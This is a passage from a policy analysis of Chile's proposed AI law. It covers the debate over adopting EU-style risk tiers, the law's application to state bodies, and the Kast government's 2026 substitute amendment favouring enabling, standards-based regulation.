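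Their claim that scientists were far from deciphering a thought is out of date. In 2023, researchers in Texas used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined. That year, Chile's Supreme Court relied partly on the amendment when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator. The court also cited older rights, so the ruling doesn't refute the argument about duplication. Their complaint about enforcement remains strong, though an AI law with an active Agency could partly address it.

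### AI in public administration

The bill would change more for the state than for most private companies. *AI laws and regulation in Chile*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that Chile has no AI-specific law in force and rates its regulatory risk as low. Public bodies have instructions on AI, including a December 2023 circular on its responsible use. But Guerra (2026), in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, a report for the Library of Congress, found that the state relies mainly on official letters, ethics codes and recommendations, which are more guidance than binding rules.

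General administrative law is stricter. Public bodies may act only within the powers the law gives them, and must give reasons for decisions that affect people's rights. If officials refused protection to a victim of domestic violence because an alert system gave her a low score, the score alone would be a poor reason, and they would need to explain which facts about her case it reflected. The bill's rules on documentation and transparency would help them do so if the alert system was on the high-risk list. But the bill doesn't specify when an official may rely on an AI system's output or when a person must make the decision.

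Fines also work badly against the state. The Agency may punish "natural or legal persons", but a central government ministry has no legal personality separate from the state's. Even if the Agency could fine a ministry, the fine would only move taxpayers' money from one public body to another. Law 21.719 deals with this by fining the head of the public body a share of their monthly salary. The AI bill has no equivalent, although state bodies run some of the systems that could do the most harm. Congress could copy the salary rule and ideally add a power to suspend the system, because fining the director would not stop the system from misjudging more people.

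## The dispute over following the European model

Readers of the bill disagree about whether a country like Chile, which imports much of the AI it uses, should adopt a single law for all sectors with European-style risk tiers. Millaleo doesn't take a side in his known writings. His 2024 article on crowdlaw draws on other countries' experience only to discuss how to involve the public in lawmaking.

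### What an importer gains and loses

If Chile copied the EU, it could benefit from work that many foreign suppliers have to do anyway. A company that sells recruitment software in Spain will have to prepare technical documentation for the EU AI Act. If Chile required the same documents, the company could reuse them with little extra work, and a shop in Santiago would get information it could never have negotiated for on its own. But this works only if the two laws match closely. Boric's bill omits the EU's declaration of conformity and doesn't make clear which duties fall on suppliers, so it would bring only part of the benefit.

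The main drawback is that enforcement would fall mostly on local users of AI, because the Agency would struggle to collect fines from foreign developers with no office in Chile. Some suppliers might also decide that a market of about 20 million people isn't worth the paperwork, although this is less likely if they already sell in the EU.

The Cámara de Comercio de Santiago warned in its 2025 slides that a few companies and countries control the cloud services, chips and underlying models that Chile depends on, which limits its autonomy. Both sides could use this warning, since it could justify stricter rules for imported systems or lighter ones to help local developers catch up. Chile does develop some AI locally. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, it led the February 2026 launch of Latam-GPT, an open-source language model trained on Latin American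 data. Boric's bill would probably have exempted Latam-GPT itself, but not a company that built a high-risk product on it.

### Sector rules and lighter rules

Chile has options other than following the EU's law or having no AI law. *Regulación de IA*, a policy report from Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, analyses Latin American rules using the nine approaches to AI regulation distinguished in a UNESCO paper. A country can combine several of them.

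In their December 2025 analysis for Centro de Políticas Públicas UC, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara prefer sector rules and technical standards to risk categories. The health regulator, for instance, could require makers of diagnostic software to report error rates for different groups of patients, and the financial regulator could set different requirements for banks. Each regulator would know its own field, and nobody would have to decide in the abstract whether a risk is "significant". They also want Chile's rules to share standards with other countries' laws. Chile could then drop the EU's tiers and still accept test results from Europe.

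Their proposal is weaker on questions that cannot be settled by testing. A technical standard can describe how to measure the accuracy of software that infers workers' emotions, but Congress would still have to decide whether employers may use the software. Bans therefore need a separate justification, and a country could adopt a short list of them without the other three risk tiers.

The free-market think tank Libertad y Desarrollo objects to the bill for a different reason. In *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), it contrasts the bill with self-regulation in the United States and warns that the bill could slow both the development and the use of AI in Chile. Because Chile imports AI, the effect on use matters more. If a clinic gives up a good diagnostic tool because compliance costs too much, its patients may be worse off. But most systems would have no specific duties under Boric's bill,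 so the size of this effect depends on the length of the ministry's list of high-risk uses, and a short, specific list would cost most companies very little.

Faro UDD (2025), from a research centre at the Universidad del Desarrollo, links Chile's debate to a wider fear among governments of falling behind Europe. It reports that the number of AI-related laws passed worldwide fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, and that only two of the 28 were highly relevant to AI. These figures suggest that Chile was not unusually late, but they don't measure whether the laws work. They also predate the EU's Act, adopted in 2024, and South Korea's general AI law, passed at the end of that year.

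### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules focus on the people AI systems harm. Daniel Manouchehri, the Socialist deputy who chairs the Chamber's science committee, said in September 2026 that the law must protect rights and hold someone responsible when an algorithm affects a person. He also wants the law to let Chile create its own technology, and argued that others will write the rules if Chileans don't.

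Self-regulation works best when customers suffer from a bad product and can switch to another. With recruitment software, the customer is the employer, not the rejected applicant. The employer may never learn that it turned away good candidates, so neither it nor the supplier has much reason to look for the error. The Chilean state's own use of AI is another warning, because it already relies mainly on guidance, which careful officials may follow but citizens can rarely enforce.

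This is a strong argument for enforceable duties, but it doesn't show that Chile needs four tiers. Congress could instead give people a right to an explanation and human review whenever a system makes an important decision about them. Law 21.719 already does much of this for automated decisions that use personal data. The high-risk tier's main advantage is that it would require checks before anyone complains, which matters most when victims can't tell that software was involved.

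### Europe's own delay

The EU has meanwhile postponed the part of its Act that Chile's bill follows most closely. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's annex, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

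Critics of the European model can fairly ask why Chile should hurry to impose duties that the EU, with far more money and staff, was not ready to apply. The EU postponed the duties partly to give standards bodies time to finish their work, which also supports the Catholic University authors' emphasis on technical standards.

Defenders can reply that the EU kept the tiers and changed the dates, and that the same amendment added a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images. They could also use the delay to propose a compromise in which Chile passes the bans now and starts its high-risk duties after the EU's take effect. Chile could then copy finished standards and would have some evidence of what compliance costs. The compromise would be less useful if the EU postponed its duties again.

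### What Kast's government announced

Science minister Ximena Lincolao set out her objections before her ministry had a text. In an interview at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, she said that Europe had legislated at a time of greater fear. A law focused only on risks, she argued, would slow innovation while every country was still experimenting. She preferred "enabling" regulation and cited advice from the UN's technology envoy to use light rules and technical guides before legislating. She also proposed an international network of sandboxes, or controlled testing spaces. GDA republished the interview from El Mercurio as *Actualmente, ninguna de nuestras iniciativas contempla incluir el artículo 8* (2026).

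Her description only partly fits Boric's bill, because the bill had its own testing spaces and left most systems almost unregulated. Her concern is more convincing about the uncertainty the bill would create, since companies might have to wait up to a year for the list of high-risk uses.

At the end of August the government announced that it would replace the whole text of Boric's bill within days. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that Lincolao called the bill "incongruous" and that the new version would draw on the United States and Singapore, whose policies aim to attract investment and innovation. A few days later Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that experts had warned that the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

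The United States and Singapore both have some binding rules on AI. The US federal government relies mainly on existing laws, specialised agencies and voluntary standards, but Congress passed a law in 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Singapore offers companies voluntary guidance and a testing toolkit, but it banned deepfakes of election candidates in 2024. Both countries' approaches also depend on institutions that Chile would find hard to copy. An American who sues a company can usually force it to hand over internal documents, while the Chilean applicant in the recruitment case would struggle to see the evidence. Singapore's voluntary approach depends on well-funded authorities that work closely with a small number of companies.

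Lincolao took a group of legislators to Washington in September, where they met Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director. The subjects they discussed included deepfakes, an area where Boric's bill is weak. In *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*, Corvalán (2026) reports that Lincolao said the planned amendment already incorporated international standards, technical guides and self-regulation. She did not want Chile to create certifications of its own that fell short of international ones.

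Felipe Ross, a deputy from Kast's Republican Party, said on the same trip that Chile should regulate identified risks, not potential ones. He argued that it would be a mistake to import the debate about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, because nobody in Latin America is developing them. But Boric's bill has no rules on general-purpose models, so it imports little of that debate. People in Chile also use these models, and faults in them can cause harm there wherever the developer is based. Ross's first point is stronger, and a law could address it by listing uses that have already caused harm somewhere.

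By early October the plan was for a more flexible text without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Lincolao called the choice between innovation and safety a false one and said she wanted to enable development and testing at every level. By then the ministry had missed its own end-of-September deadline.

Disagreement inside the government may have caused part of the delay. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the ministry that handles relations with Congress, and the President's advisers raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft. The draft offered technology companies 100% accelerated depreciation, which would presumably let them deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits at once instead of over several years. A company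 that bought servers with a five-year life could deduct five times as much in the first year, so the Treasury would collect some of the tax later.

The tax break fits Lincolao's pitch in Geneva that renewable energy is a reason to build AI infrastructure in Chile. It has little to do with the risk tiers, because Boric's bill regulates those who supply or use AI systems. A company that only rented out computing power would have had few duties under the bill.

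### What the government filed

The Senate's science committee stopped waiting on 26 October 2026 and voted on the existing bill. Its five members unanimously approved the idea of legislating, which left the bill ready for the full Senate (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*, 2026). In *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) stresses that such a vote shows support for having an AI law but doesn't settle any of its articles. Senators who disagree about risk tiers could all vote for it. The committee proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments, subject to the full Senate's approval.

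The government filed its substitute amendment that day. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe it as an enabling framework law that focuses heavily on the state and lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation. Lincolao said the amendment "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

| Issue | Boric's 2024 bill | Plans and drafts, August to November 2026 | Amendment filed on 4 December 2026 |
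|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Duties that increase with risk | More flexible rules without risk categories | Enabling framework law with a focus on the state |
| Prior authorisation | None | Freedom to develop and test at every level | None |
| Compliance | Seven duties for high-risk systems, and fines of up to 20,000 UTM | International standards and self-regulation | Penalties left to sectoral and general laws |
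| Tax incentives | None | 100% accelerated depreciation | Left for debate in Congress |

The freedom from prior authorisation changes little, because Boric's bill didn't require permits either. The change to penalties is much larger. Under Boric's bill, an employer who used software to infer workers' emotions could face the maximum fine. If penalties come only from other laws, a worker would have to show that the employer broke labour or data protection rules. That may be possible, because the software processes personal data. Proving a breach would be harder with a system that controls a dam, where the only relevant rules may predate AI.

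Existing authorities would presumably do most of the supervision, each under its own law. This resembles the Catholic University proposal. But a sector approach works only if the sectors have suitable rules, and many of Chile's were written before companies used AI widely. The Agency would still have a role in protecting personal data. However, Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026) describes a proposal to postpone Law 21.719. If Congress also approved the postponement, it would reduce the AI law's own penalties while delaying one of the main laws meant to replace them.

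The focus on the state could be an improvement, because general administrative law allows disciplinary action against officials, which suits ministries better than the fines in Boric's bill. The amendment would help most if it turned existing guidance into duties that citizens could enforce, such as a duty to explain decisions that relied on AI.

The amendment also leaves the use of copyrighted works open for debate. Earlier in 2026, Kast's wider economic reform bill included a clause that would have let developers train AI on published works without permission or payment. EU SEE's *Provision in Kast's sweeping reform bill* reports that the clause alarmed organisations of writers, journalists and artists, and that legislators rejected it. Lincolao said in July that none of her ministry's initiatives included the clause. Boric's AI bill had proposed a similar exception, so the sides in the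 copyright dispute aren't the same as those in the dispute over the European model.

When the amendment arrived, the committee had voted only on the general idea of an AI law. The committee can adopt the new text, change it or keep the old one. If the Senate changes the bill, it must return to the Chamber of Deputies, which approved the risk tiers in 2025. If the Chamber rejected the changes, a joint committee of deputies and senators would have to negotiate a compromise.

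### Millaleo's arguments and the new text

Millaleo is not known to have commented on the amendment, so this paragraph draws inferences from his earlier work. His 2015 argument that companies make rules through code applies at least as well to the new approach. Self-regulation would give companies more say over how their systems treat people. Many international standards also come from private bodies, where industry experts do much of the drafting. If responsibility should grow with the power to set rules, as Millaleo argued, a government that gives companies more of this power should make it easier to hold them liable. Leaving penalties to older laws probably makes this harder, unless those laws already cover the harm.

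Removing the tiers would also remove two applications of his work. His argument about code supported putting the domestic-violence alert on the high-risk list. Without a list, the choice of the score that triggers a warning could stay hidden unless the rules for the state required officials to disclose it. The standard of traceable contributions from his 2024 article could also no longer be applied to the process of making the list.

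The standard still applies to Congress. The Senate committee could invite comments on the amendment and publish how it handled each proposal, including those it rejected. This would be especially useful because the government worked out much of the new text in private and is asking senators to replace a version that the Chamber already debated and approved.
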